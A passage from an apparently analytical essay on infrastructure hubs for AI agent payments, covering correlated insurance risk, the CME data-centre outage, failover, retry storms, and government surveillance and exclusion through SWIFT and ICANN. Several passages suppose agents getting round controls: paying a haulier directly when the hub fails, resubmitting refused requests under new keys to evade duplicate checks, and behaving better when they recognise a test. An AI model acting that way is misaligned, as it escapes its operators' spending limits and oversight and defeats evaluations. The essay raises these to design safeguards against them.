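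One of Nagaraj and Lee's examples is a settlement agent, a firm that processes a large share of payments between banks. If the firm watched the flow of payments more closely, an attacker with a fixed amount of effort might try to corrupt the ledger instead. Nagaraj and Lee recommend checks before settlement and separate confirmation of large, irreversible batches.

They also recommend dividing settlement into isolated blocks. If a fault would spread to a share *S* of all agents in an undivided network, dividing them into *m* equal blocks limits a fault that starts in one block to *S*/*m* of all agents, which is at most 1/*m*. In their simulation, a fault that reaches 80% of an undivided network reaches 20% with four blocks and 5% with sixteen.

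The limit applies to each point of entry, so an attacker who gets into four of sixteen blocks can reach 20% of the agents, and one who gets into all sixteen can reach 80%, the same as with no blocks. Separate blocks therefore need separate passwords, staff and suppliers. If every block relies on the same AI model, a flaw in that model affects them all. Using separate blocks also reduces netting.

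Firms may not pay for enough prevention on their own, because each one ignores the harm its failure does to others. In a simulated network of 200 firms, expected harm fell by 39% when each firm was made to invest as much in prevention as was best for the whole group. This supports compulsory safeguards, though not necessarily a compulsory hub.

### Insuring one event ten thousand times

A hub that guarantees agents built on one model may be insuring the same event many times over. Suppose it covers 10,000 freight agents and pays €1,800 for each failed job. Each agent handles one job a day, with a 0.1% chance of failing at it. The hub holds €45,000 each day, enough to cover 25 failures.

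| How agents fail | Average claims per day | Days when €45,000 is not enough | Claims on such a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | €18,000 | about 2 in 100,000 | usually just over €45,000 |
| All together | €18,000 | 1 in 1,000 | €18 million |
| Mostly independently, with a tenth of the risk shared | €18,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | nearly always €18 million |

The claim holds for whatever part of the risk the agents share. A fair premium is €1.80 per job in every row, so a hub that looked only at average claims would see no difference. Past claims might not reveal the problem either, because if a tenth of the risk is shared, the chance of an €18 million day within ten years is only about 31%. Until that day, the hub's records would look much like those of a hub with independent agents.

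The assumption that all 10,000 agents fail together is extreme. The agents have different instructions and routes, and a misread road closure affects only the lorries that were going to use that road. But if a shared fault affected 5% of the agents, claims would still reach €900,000, twenty times what the hub has ready.

FICC's proposal suggests a better way to size the fund. FICC groups affiliated companies because they could fail together, and a hub could group agents by model for the same reason. If the two most popular models ran 80% of the agents, a fund that covered the failure of both would need €14.4 million. Keeping that money available at 5% a year would cost €720,000, or about 11% of a year's average claims. That seems affordable, but if failures were ten times rarer, the fund would cost more each year than the average claims.

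The hub would also have to know which model each agent uses, though different models with similar training could share a flaw. It would need to halt the faulty agents the same day a flaw appeared, or claims could exhaust the fund the next day. If the hub capped its payments for any single event to stay solvent, customers would receive only part of their money when thousands of them made claims at once.

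## When the hub stops working

A hub with enough money to cover every claim can still stop working if its computers fail. On the night of 27 November 2025, trading on CME's futures and options markets stopped for almost eleven hours because the data center that houses its main computers had overheated.

### The CME outage

CME sold the building, a data centre in Aurora, Illinois, to CyrusOne in 2016 and has rented space there since. According to CyrusOne, staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system became overloaded (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). CME added that the first repair attempts made the problem worse and that several chillers then failed. The temperature inside rose above 38°C, according to Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025)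 in *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*.

The timeline below draws on The DESK's *CME markets down as data centre overheats*, Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025) and Chepkova's *CME to Resume Trading, but the Outage Left Brokers ‘Flying Blind’* (2025).

| Chicago time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 November, 4:19 a.m. | CyrusOne first tells its clients, including CME, about emerging problems |
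| 8:40 p.m. | Trading in futures and options stops |
| 9:32 p.m. | CME says it expects a solution "in the near term" |
| 9:38 p.m. | CME's currency platform, EBS, stops too |
| 11:00 p.m. | CME names the cooling fault as the cause |
| 28 November, 7:30 a.m. | Futures and options reopen |

The first warning came more than 16 hours before the halt, though Bloomberg reports about 12. CME had a backup site near New York but decided not to switch to it because its information indicated a short outage.

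Moving to New York would have taken away some traders' speed advantage and probably left some without a working connection. Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025) explains that exchanges usually match orders in one place, and that traders put their own equipment nearby to save fractions of a second. Keeping everyone close together also meant that the heat affected firms with servers in the same building. Some banks that clear for clients had to turn them away, as Clancy (2025) reports in *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients*.

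The outage also affected people who weren't trading on CME. Currency futures are only about 2% as large as the main currency market, but dealers there use futures prices as a guide. *CME outage sparks FX soul search* reports that while CME was down, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices grew to two to four times its normal width, and to as much as 124 times for some firms. A hub for agents could also become a reference point. If hauliers based their prices on the hub's latest bookings, an outage would disrupt even jobs that never pass through it.

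Traders had few alternatives. A trader who needed to close a CME contract that night could not have closed it at FMX, a new rival exchange, because FMX clears elsewhere. The DESK's *CME Group outage boosts FMX's case, BofA says* still describes the outage as good publicity for FMX.

Bursa Malaysia's derivatives trade on CME's platform, so trading in them stopped for the whole day. But *CME Outage is 'True Black Swan'* (Basar, 2025) quotes a notice from the exchange that settlement continued as normal. This is an argument for keeping a hub's functions on separate systems, so that if the gateway fails, firms can still look up old records and receive money they have already earned.

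### What happened afterwards

The CFTC said at the time that it was aware of the outage and was doing routine market monitoring. Gary Gensler, who had led both the CFTC and the SEC, expected regulators to keep examining it (Bloomberg, *US Regulators Surely Looking at CME Outage, Gensler Says*, 2025). A year later, the CFTC does not appear to have published any findings or penalised anyone. It may also have had fewer staff to investigate the outage. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Durbin (2026), senators asked about reports that the CFTC's Chicago office had gone from 20 enforcement lawyers to none.

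CME told shareholders in its annual report (CME Group, *Form 10-K*, 2026) that the outage's effect on its business was limited and not material. This is probably true, and it is a problem for supervisors, because customers bore most of the cost and CME lost little. On 25 February 2026, the day before CME filed the report, another fault stopped trading in natural gas futures for about 50 minutes on the March contract's last trading day (*CME restarts gas and metals futures trading after glitch*). Finance Magnates' *CME Breaks Down Again* lists further problems that winter, including a two-minute halt in January that distorted the settlement price of natural gas.

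CME nevertheless wants some of its markets to stay open all the time. In July the CFTC stopped it from launching round-the-clock crude oil futures, according to Gibson Dunn's *Derivatives, Legislative and Regulatory Weekly Update (July 10, 2026)* (2026). The regulator is due to discuss the idea with the industry on 15 December (Bulusu 2026), and the agenda includes infrastructure, staffing and operational readiness (Crowdfund Insider 2026). A market that never closes has no weekend break for repairs and tests. Agents work at all hours, so a hub for them would have this problem from the start.

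### Two hours to resume

Under international standards that central banks and securities regulators published in 2012, clearinghouses and payment systems should plan to have their critical computer systems running again within two hours of a disruption. They should also be able to complete settlement by the end of that day, even in extreme circumstances. The standards don't cover exchanges' trading platforms.

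CME's clearinghouse has missed this target. Two incidents in the last quarter of 2025 took it down for a total of 8 hours and 31 minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *CME’s Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026). At least one of them must have lasted more than four hours.

The two-hour target also limits how long a hub can wait before it moves to a backup site:

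longest wait = 2 hours − time needed to switch

If switching takes 90 minutes, the hub has to decide within 30. At CME, that deadline would have passed at 9:10 p.m., before the company told clients it expected a solution soon. A fixed deadline would sometimes cause an unnecessary switch, but it wouldn't depend on a supplier's repair estimate, which may be too optimistic. The hub could also use early warnings to prepare the backup site, which would shorten the switch.

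### Failures elsewhere

A backup is useful only if the switch to it works. On 1 October 2020, a memory fault disabled a storage device at the Tokyo Stock Exchange. A second device should have taken over automatically, but a setting was wrong because the manufacturer's manual had described it incorrectly. The exchange could have restarted its system that day, but it had already accepted orders from brokers and had no agreed rules for handling those orders. After consulting brokers, it stayed closed for the whole day.

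A supplier can fail while the hub keeps running. In January 2023, criminals attacked ION, whose software many brokers use to process derivatives trades. The exchanges and clearinghouses were unharmed, but brokers had to process trades by hand for days, and the CFTC postponed its weekly report on traders' positions for about three weeks. The CFTC did not supervise ION directly because it was a software supplier. In January 2024, the CFTC proposed requiring brokers and swap dealers to manage the risks from their suppliers and prepare recovery plans. It withdrew the proposal in September 2025 (CFTC 2025), two months before another supplier's failure stopped CME. In remarks on the CFTC's website, one of its commissioners had argued for examining whether the rules on protecting computer systems should also cover critical suppliers.

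In November 2023, an attack on the US broker of ICBC, a Chinese bank, showed how a market can survive the loss of one member. The broker settled US Treasury trades for other firms. When it disconnected its systems, it had to send settlement details by messenger on a USB stick, and for a time it owed Bank of New York Mellon $9 billion. Customers sent their trades through other firms, and the Treasury market kept working. Customers of a hub for agents would likewise need a second way to connect. The hub would also have to check that a member's systems were clean before letting it return, which could easily take longer than two hours.

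The failures at Amazon Web Services (AWS) on 20 October 2025 and Cloudflare on 18 November affected far more companies. AWS rents out computing power, and Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The AWS failure took down the AI company Perplexity, among many others, and the Cloudflare failure kept many people out of ChatGPT and Claude. AI agents depended on AWS and Cloudflare because the firms that built the agents, or the websites that the agents visited, had chosen the same suppliers. No law had made either company a hub for agents. On the day of the Cloudflare failure, EU authorities happened to publish their first list of critical technology suppliers to financial firms, which included AWS but not Cloudflare.

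### How often two hubs fail together

A hub that works 99.9% of the time is down for 8.8 hours a year. Data centre operators aim for 99.999%, or about five minutes of downtime a year, according to Bloomberg's *KKR, GIP Data Center Ambitions Face Setback in CyrusOne Outage* (2025). CME's clearinghouse was down for 16 hours and 50 minutes in 2025, which is 99.8% availability counting every hour of the year.

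The average doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. A haulier would hardly notice the 8.8 hours if they were spread out as 86 seconds a day, but a single outage of that length could make a whole day's deliveries late.

A second hub helps a great deal if the two fail independently. Each is down for a thousandth of the year, so both are down for a millionth of it, or about half a minute. But hubs may share a power supply, a cloud company or a faulty update. If *u* is the share of the year that each hub is down, and *c* is the share of that downtime with a common cause, then both are down for this share of the year:

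*c* × *u* + ((1 − *c*) × *u*)²

| Downtime with a common cause | Two hubs, both down | Three hubs, all down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| 1% | 5 minutes 46 seconds | 5 minutes 15 seconds |
| 10% | 53 minutes | 53 minutes |

If a common cause accounts for 10% of the downtime, the two hubs are down together about a hundred times as long as they would be if their failures were independent, and a third hub makes almost no difference. The money for a third hub would be better spent on removing what the hubs have in common, for example by using different cloud companies and never updating both on the same day. Shared causes aren't always obvious from outside. A post on the traders' forum NexusFi, a weak source, describes a cooling failure at an AWS site in Virginia that slowed CME's trading screens.

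The table also assumes that every agent can use every hub. If the furniture maker is connected only to hub 1 and the haulier only to hub 2, a booking between them needs both hubs to be working. If the hubs fail independently, outages would block the booking for 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. Other dependencies add up in the same way. If a booking needs an identity register, a gateway, a payment network and an AI model, each working 99.9% of the time, it will be impossible for about 35 hours a year. Several hubs therefore improve reliability only if firms can switch between them, and even then firms lose some of the netting.

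### What agents do when the hub doesn't answer

Suppose the hub fails just as the furniture maker's agent is booking the lorry to Lyon. The agent could respond in several ways.

| Response | What happens to the tables | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and tell a person | They wait until someone acts | Nobody is there to read the message |
| Queue the booking | The agent books when the hub returns | The price or the deadline has changed |
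| Keep trying | The agent books when a request gets through | Too many requests, or two lorries |
| Pay another way | They may leave on time | No check, no record and no spending limit |

An AI agent may choose for itself what to do, whereas conventional software does what its programmers decided. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* distinguishes the goal, which the user sets, from the means, which the agent chooses and can change as it learns more. An agent can also recruit other agents and make payments directly. If its goal is to get forty tables to Lyon by Thursday, it may see a hub that has stopped responding as an obstacle, and a stablecoin payment straight to the haulier as a sensible solution. The paper warns that an agent might break free of restrictions that prevent it from reaching its goal.

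The safest protection is the one described earlier, an agent that can pay only through the gateway. But the company then depends completely on the hub. A good fallback is an employee with ordinary access to the company's bank account, who is slow but can book the one lorry that has to leave tonight.

A routing requirement would need an exception for outages, like the SEC staff guidance on trading directly when a clearinghouse is down. The hub's supervisor, not each agent, should decide when the exception applies and announce the decision in a signed message that agents can check. Otherwise, an agent that lost its own internet connection or read a false report of an outage might conclude that the hub had failed and the rules no longer applied. The announcement would have to come from a system that doesn't depend on the hub.

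### Surges of retries

Repeated requests can keep a hub down after engineers have fixed the original fault. Suppose a hub can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 600. After a ten-minute outage, 360,000 requests are waiting. If each agent sends its request once and waits, the hub can clear the backlog in 15 minutes with its spare capacity of 400 requests a second.

Now suppose every waiting agent gives up after ten seconds and tries again. The hub receives 36,000 requests a second, 36 times what it can process. If it takes them in order, it soon spends nearly all its capacity on requests that agents have already abandoned and replaced, so it completes almost no transactions.

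Retries also multiply along a chain. If the furniture maker's agent tries the freight agent three times, the freight agent tries the data agent three times for each of those, and the data agent does the same with the hub, the hub can receive 27 requests for one road report.

Something similar happened during the AWS failure. The database where the problem began was working again in less than three hours. But the system that manages AWS's servers had so much work waiting that tasks expired before it could finish them, and each expired task went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system. New servers didn't start normally again until about eleven hours after the database recovered.

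The usual remedy is for each program to wait longer after every failure, for instance by doubling the delay, and to add a random amount so that they don't all retry at the same moment. A hub can also reject excess requests immediately and give each agent a time to come back. These rules should run in ordinary code outside the AI model. A model trained to be helpful might respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, sending it under a new key or asking a second agent to try, and the hub's check for duplicates would then miss the repeated request.

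### Refuse everything or let everything through

If the gateway can't check payments, suppliers must either refuse them all or accept them unchecked. In the earlier example of 100,000 freight payments a day, the gateway caught nine of the ten mistakes made each day. Each mistake was worth €1,800, and a wrongful refusal cost €100. About 41,700 payments would fall due during a ten-hour outage. Refusing them all would cost about €4.2 million. Accepting them all would normally cost less than €7,000, because the gateway would have caught only about four mistakes in that time.

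On these numbers, refusing everything is cheaper only if more than about 5% of the payments, or some 2,200, are bad. That is very unlikely on an ordinary night, but bad payments may be more common during an outage. A single fault in a popular freight agent could produce several thousand bad bookings. A thief also has a good reason to bring the hub down if suppliers are known to accept everything during an outage.

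Systems don't always fail the way their designers chose. During the Cloudflare failure, one version of its software returned errors. An older version kept working but scored every visitor as an obvious bot, so websites that blocked bots also blocked people.

When a bank's computers don't respond, Visa or Mastercard can approve payments on the bank's behalf, within limits the bank has set in advance. A hub for agents could similarly give each firm a signed emergency allowance, which suppliers could check without contacting the hub. The allowance might be €50, enough for 25 road reports but not for a lorry. With 20,000 firms, losses couldn't exceed €1 million, provided that each allowance names a single supplier so that an agent can't spend it twice. Actions that can't be undone should always wait until the hub is working again.

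### Restarting and testing

Reopening everything at once would invite a surge of retries. CME reopened in stages, with its bond and currency platforms before futures. Even then, some firms held back until they were sure that the problem was fixed, as Doherty and colleagues report. A hub for agents could restart in this order:

1. Restore the register of firms and the list of withdrawn authorisations, so that an agent suspended before the outage stays suspended.
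2. Work out which payments went through before the failure, and add any emergency payments to each firm's spending total.
3. Answer questions about earlier requests, but accept no new ones. Many agents will find that their booking succeeded and stop trying.
4. Accept cancellations, so that agents can withdraw bookings they no longer need.
5. Accept new payments gradually, beginning with those that have the nearest deadlines. Reject any queued request that is past its expiry time.

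Step 5 requires every request to have an expiry time from the start. Expiry times would also settle in advance what happens to orders placed before a halt, which is the question that kept Tokyo closed.

The best way to test a backup site is to run the hub from it, perhaps for a week every few months. This would reveal a wrong setting like the one in Tokyo while the main site was still available. Tests should include suppliers and members, and some should start without warning on a holiday night, when few staff are working.

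Agents need testing as well. Before admitting an agent, the hub could put it in a simulated market, give it an urgent job and stop responding. The agent would pass if it waited or called a person, and fail if it flooded the hub with requests or found another way to pay. The hub would have to repeat the test whenever the agent's model changed, and some agents might recognise the simulation and behave better in it than they would in a real outage.

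## Governments using hubs to watch and exclude

Even a hub that never breaks down can stop serving a firm on a government's orders. Governments may also want to read the hub's records. They have made such demands of banks, card companies and the operators of the internet's naming system, with very different results.

### Two uses of a central node

Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized Interdependence* that worldwide networks tend to grow around a few central nodes. New users join the service that already has the most users, and leaving makes sense only if many others leave too. Companies build these networks to save money, but a government with power over a central node can use it in two ways. It can collect information on everyone whose business passes through the node, which they call the "panopticon effect", after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. It can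 also cut opponents off from the network, which they call the "chokepoint effect".

A government can use hubs to watch and exclude others only if traffic depends on one or a few of them. The oil market is hard to use in this way because it has many sellers. The government also needs legal or physical control of the hubs, and domestic institutions that let it use that control, such as a sanctions office or a law on subpoenas. The EU has often lacked such institutions because its members have to agree unanimously on sanctions.

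Critics mostly dispute how much this power achieves. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, thinks this power makes governments more likely to attempt coercion but no more likely to succeed. US financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela, for example, had not produced concessions. Drezner also warns that commentators now describe almost anything as "weaponized". The historian Harold James argues that a dominant country that uses its position too often drives others to build alternatives. Stuster (2021), in *The New Network Literature*, is less sure, because a rising power such as China would probably build its own networks anyway.

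Cutting customers off from a hub harms them whether or not their government gives in to the coercion. A haulier, for example, loses its business.

### How the United States gained access to SWIFT

Most international bank transfers start with a message over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks. If the furniture maker buys timber from Turkey, its bank sends a SWIFT message with the names, accounts and amount. The money itself passes through accounts that banks keep with one another, not through SWIFT.

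Banks founded SWIFT in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a single rival, now called Citibank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and had to open its membership more widely. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions used it. The ruling was good for competition, but Farrell and Newman point out that it also made more banks dependent on SWIFT. An open-access rule for agent hubs could have the same side effect, because a hub open to everyone would hold records on all its participants.

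In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for SWIFT's data. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury demanded the data by subpoena. SWIFT kept a complete copy of its records in Virginia, so it could hardly refuse. Newspapers revealed the secret programme in June 2006, which angered European officials. According to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, Belgium's privacy regulator first found that SWIFT had broken the law, then concluded in December 2008 that it had complied.

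At the end of 2009 SWIFT stopped storing some of the data in the United States (U.S. Treasury Department 2019), so the Treasury needed the EU's agreement to get it. The European Parliament rejected an interim deal in February 2010 (AICGS 2011), and a revised one took effect that August. The Treasury may use the data only against terrorism, and each search must start from information about a particular suspect. The agreement also requires an EU official to be present when US officials receive the data (Associated Press 2010). Europol, the EU's police agency, must approve each request.

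These limits were better than none, but the checks were weak at first. In 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors found that the US requests were too vague to verify, yet Europol had approved all of them. The European Commission (2010) defended the programme, saying it had produced significant intelligence for EU countries. That may well be true, but the Commission had negotiated the agreement and was arguing for its adoption.

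### Cutting off Iranian and Russian banks

In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and another 25 institutions used SWIFT to send payment messages. In early 2012, a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it continued to serve Iranian institutions. That March, the EU banned messaging services for listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Lifting the ban became one of Iran's main aims in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

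Farrell and Newman attribute the 2012 ban to joint pressure. They doubt the EU would have acted alone, and think the United States might have struggled if Europe had resisted. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear deal and threatened SWIFT again. The EU wanted the Iranian banks to stay connected, but SWIFT disconnected several of them, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. A hub's home government may therefore be unable to protect the hub's customers if another government can punish the hub.

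After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks on 12 March. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, followed in June. Gazprombank stayed connected because European companies were paying for Russian gas through it. Cutting off a bank also hurts its customers' trading partners, so governments tend to spare the banks they need most.

Russia had been preparing since 2014, when Western politicians first suggested such a ban. Its central bank built SPFS, a messaging system that lets Russian banks send one another payment instructions without SWIFT. SPFS is used much less abroad, where it had about 160 users in 20 countries in 2024. The central bank stopped naming users in 2022 to protect them from sanctions, so outsiders can't easily tell how much they use it. In 2024 the EU barred its companies outside Russia from connecting to SPFS, and the United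 States warned foreign banks that joining could bring sanctions.

China's alternative, CIPS, is much larger. It settles payments in yuan as well as carrying messages. At the end of August 2026 it had 1,853 participants, 211 of them connected directly, according to 经济日报's *规模稳步增长，服务更多场景* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper. FXC Intelligence (2026) reports these volumes:

| Period in 2026 | Value per day |
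|---|---|
| March average, a record | 920.5 billion yuan ($133.5 billion) |
| Busiest day, in April | 1.22 trillion yuan ($178.5 billion) |
| May average | 674 billion yuan ($99 billion) |

CIPS handled about 36,000 payments a day in March. SWIFT already carried about 18 million messages a day in 2016, though many were not payment instructions. CIPS still relies on SWIFT to carry the messages for a large share of its payments, so it only partly frees its users from depending on SWIFT. In June 2026 the yuan accounted for less than 3% of the value of payments sent through SWIFT, and the dollar for 51%.

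FXC Intelligence links the March record to US attacks on Iran and greater demand for yuan in the Middle East. This fits James's argument that overuse drives countries away. But volumes in May were only 5% higher than a year earlier, so the effect may have been temporary.

### Why .ru stayed online

On 28 February 2022 Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN, the California non-profit that coordinates the internet's names, to take Russia's domains offline. To find a website whose address ends in .ru, a computer first consults a central directory, the root, which shows where to find the list of .ru addresses. Removing .ru from the root would gradually have made all those sites unreachable by name. Fedorov also asked ICANN to help revoke Russian sites' security certificates and to shut down the root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg.

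ICANN refused Ukraine's request for sanctions against Russia. Its reply, which appears in OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia. ICANN refuses!* (2022), said that for country-code domains, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised parties in the country concerned, and that no agreed policy lets it disconnect a domain on its own initiative. It also said that independent organisations run the root servers, other companies issue the security certificates, and ICANN has no authority to impose sanctions.

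Some companies that sell domain names, including GoDaddy and Namecheap, restricted their Russian business. Murphy (2022), in *ICANN bigwigs support sanctions on Russian domains*, reports that 36 internet policy veterans proposed a narrower measure, a shared list of sanctioned addresses that networks could block.

Addresses ending in .com are much easier to remove. One US company, Verisign, maintains the master list, and a US court can order it to redirect a single name, wherever the owner lives. In February 2012 US authorities took over the gambling site bodog.com this way, although its owner had registered it through a Canadian company. Such seizures are a problem for Farrell and Newman's claim that the United States could watch internet traffic but lacked the institutions to cut others off. The claim may describe US relations with the big platforms, but US courts had been seizing .com addresses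 for years.

ICANN could probably have had .ru removed, because it manages the contents of the root, so its refusal was not purely technical. But Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, ICANN's rules had no procedure for such a request, and the removal would have affected every .ru site instead of one offender. US courts do have power over ICANN, but in 2016 an appeals court declined to give victims of terrorism control of Iran's domain, .ir, because of the harm to everyone else who relied on the system. The US government had also argued against the transfer. ICANN's neutrality therefore depends partly on restraint by the United States, where it is based.

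### Russian cards that kept working

In March 2022 Visa and Mastercard suspended business in Russia. Cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad, and foreign cards stopped working in Russia. Russians could still use their Visa and Mastercard cards at home, because a Russian company already processed all domestic card payments. The government had set up that company after the two networks cut off several Russian banks in 2014.

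The networks made this decision themselves, and it went further than blocking the banks on sanctions lists. A rule that limited only governments would not have prevented it.

| Hub | Who could exclude | What the target could still do |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | the EU by law, the United States by threatening sanctions | send instructions another way, more slowly or at greater cost |
| ICANN's root | ICANN, but its rules gave it no authority to do so | carry on as before |
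| The .com registry | US courts | move to an ending run from another country |
| Visa and Mastercard in Russia | the companies | pay by card inside Russia |

### What a hub for agents would reveal

A routing requirement would help create the conditions that Farrell and Newman describe, because firms would have to use a central node. Having several hubs would not necessarily prevent this, since they might all rely on a common register of firms, which would then be the central node. The country where the register's operator is based could use existing laws to demand records or require the operator to exclude firms.

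A hub's records could also reveal far more than a bank's. Suppose the furniture maker told its agent that the tables had to reach Lyon in time for a trade fair, and authorised it to spend up to €2,000.

| Information | Bank message for the €1,800 payment | Full hub record |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid whom | yes | yes |
| What the money was for | a short reference at most | goods, route and deadline |
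| The most the firm would have paid | no | €2,000 |
| Offers it turned down | no | each haulier's price |
| Why it wanted the job done | no | the instructions to the agent |

The US Treasury uses SWIFT data mainly to trace payments that have already happened. A hub that checks each step of a transaction could show a government what a firm is planning in time to stop it. This would help stop fraud, but it would also reveal a company's bid for a government contract before bidding closed. Any prompts the hub sees (the instructions people give an agent) may also contain medical details, legal advice or trade secrets that have nothing to do with the purchase.

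Exclusion could be just as broad, stopping activity that a government has no objection to. In February 2011, US authorities seized the domain mooo.com because of child abuse images at one of its addresses. Tens of thousands of unrelated sites used the same domain, and for a few days their visitors saw a notice about child pornography. Similarly, a single credential at a hub could cover a company's agents for freight, timber and wages. If a government had it revoked over one suspicious payment, all of those agents would stop, and a delivery already on the road might be stranded.

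The operator might not even need to revoke anything. If credentials expire quickly, it could exclude a firm by declining to renew them.

Foreign firms would notice these risks. Drezner suggests that networks such as SWIFT grew partly because private organisations built them and nobody expected governments to use them for coercion. Potential members have been warier of energy and transport networks, where governments are more visible. A compulsory hub would look political from the start, and other countries would probably insist on running their own.

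### Reasons to give governments this power

Some of these powers are worth having. If a thief steals a company's credential, the company will want every hub to reject it within seconds. An agent that is deleting other firms' files may be running on a rented server under a false name, and disconnecting it could be much faster than finding its owner. An arms dealer under sanctions could easily evade them by buying parts through an agent if no one was allowed to block it.

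A hub needs some power to exclude agents in order to do part of its job. But the command to stop a dangerous agent is technically the same as the command to stop a political opponent's agent. Only rules about who may give the order, on what evidence and for how long can distinguish the two uses.

### How well the safeguards would work

**Keeping less data** is probably the strongest protection, because the hub can't give a government records it doesn't have. The furniture maker and the haulier could keep the details of their deal themselves, while the hub stored only the parties, the amount and a code calculated from those details, as AP2 does with a shopping basket. In a dispute, either firm could produce its copy for the hub to check against the code. The hub could delete its own data after the deadline for complaints.

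This has limits. A hub that judges whether work was done has to see the evidence, at least for a while. Even a list of who pays whom can reveal a planned takeover or a visit to a clinic. Investigators could still demand the full record from either firm or from the company that runs the AI model, and a government could order the hub to start keeping more records.

**Requiring a court order** would rule out access like the Treasury's early use of SWIFT, which relied on subpoenas that no judge had to approve. But judges often hear only the government's side. In November 2010 US authorities seized the music blog dajaz1.com over alleged copyright infringement, kept it for about a year under secret extensions, and then returned it without bringing a case. An order should therefore name the agent, expire after a short time, and give the firm a hearing before any renewal.

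Governments can also avoid the courts by pressuring companies. Stuster describes how, under US pressure, payment firms stopped serving WikiLeaks and Amazon stopped hosting it after it had published secret US documents. A hub would therefore need a legal duty to keep serving a firm unless the hub received a valid order to stop or the firm had broken a published rule.

**Sharing control among countries** would make abuse harder. Suppose five countries each appoint an authority to vote on exclusions. As an invented example, each has a 90% chance of approving a justified request within an hour and a 10% chance of approving an abusive one. If each approves with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least three approve is:

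10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Approvals needed | Justified request succeeds within an hour | Abusive request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | more than 99.9% | 41% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% |

The case for requiring three votes assumes that members decide independently, which allies rarely do. If three of the five always vote together, they decide everything, so an abusive request again has a 10% chance of passing. The United States also got what it wanted from SWIFT in 2018 without any vote. Shared control helps only if no single member can punish the operator for obeying the others, which is hard to guarantee while the operator needs dollars, cloud services or staff from any one member's territory.

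In an emergency, the rules could let one authority suspend an agent for 24 hours. The suspension would then end unless three authorities confirmed it. The rules would also have to bar a second suspension on the same evidence, so that one authority couldn't renew it every day.

The right to challenge an exclusion is of little use if the challenge takes too long. The EU put the Iranian Bank Mellat on its sanctions list in 2010, and SWIFT disconnected it in 2012. An EU court annulled the listing in January 2013, but the listing stayed in force while EU governments appealed. The EU lifted it under the nuclear deal in January 2016, a month before the governments lost their appeal.

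A haulier with enough cash for a month could not survive such a delay. It would need a first ruling within days, from someone independent of both the hub and the government that requested the exclusion. Unless the order covered the whole company, the hub should stop only the suspect agent and let the haulier's other agents finish their jobs, collect what customers owe and pay wages. If the haulier won, the government should pay for the lost business, which would also give governments a reason to check their evidence before requesting an exclusion.
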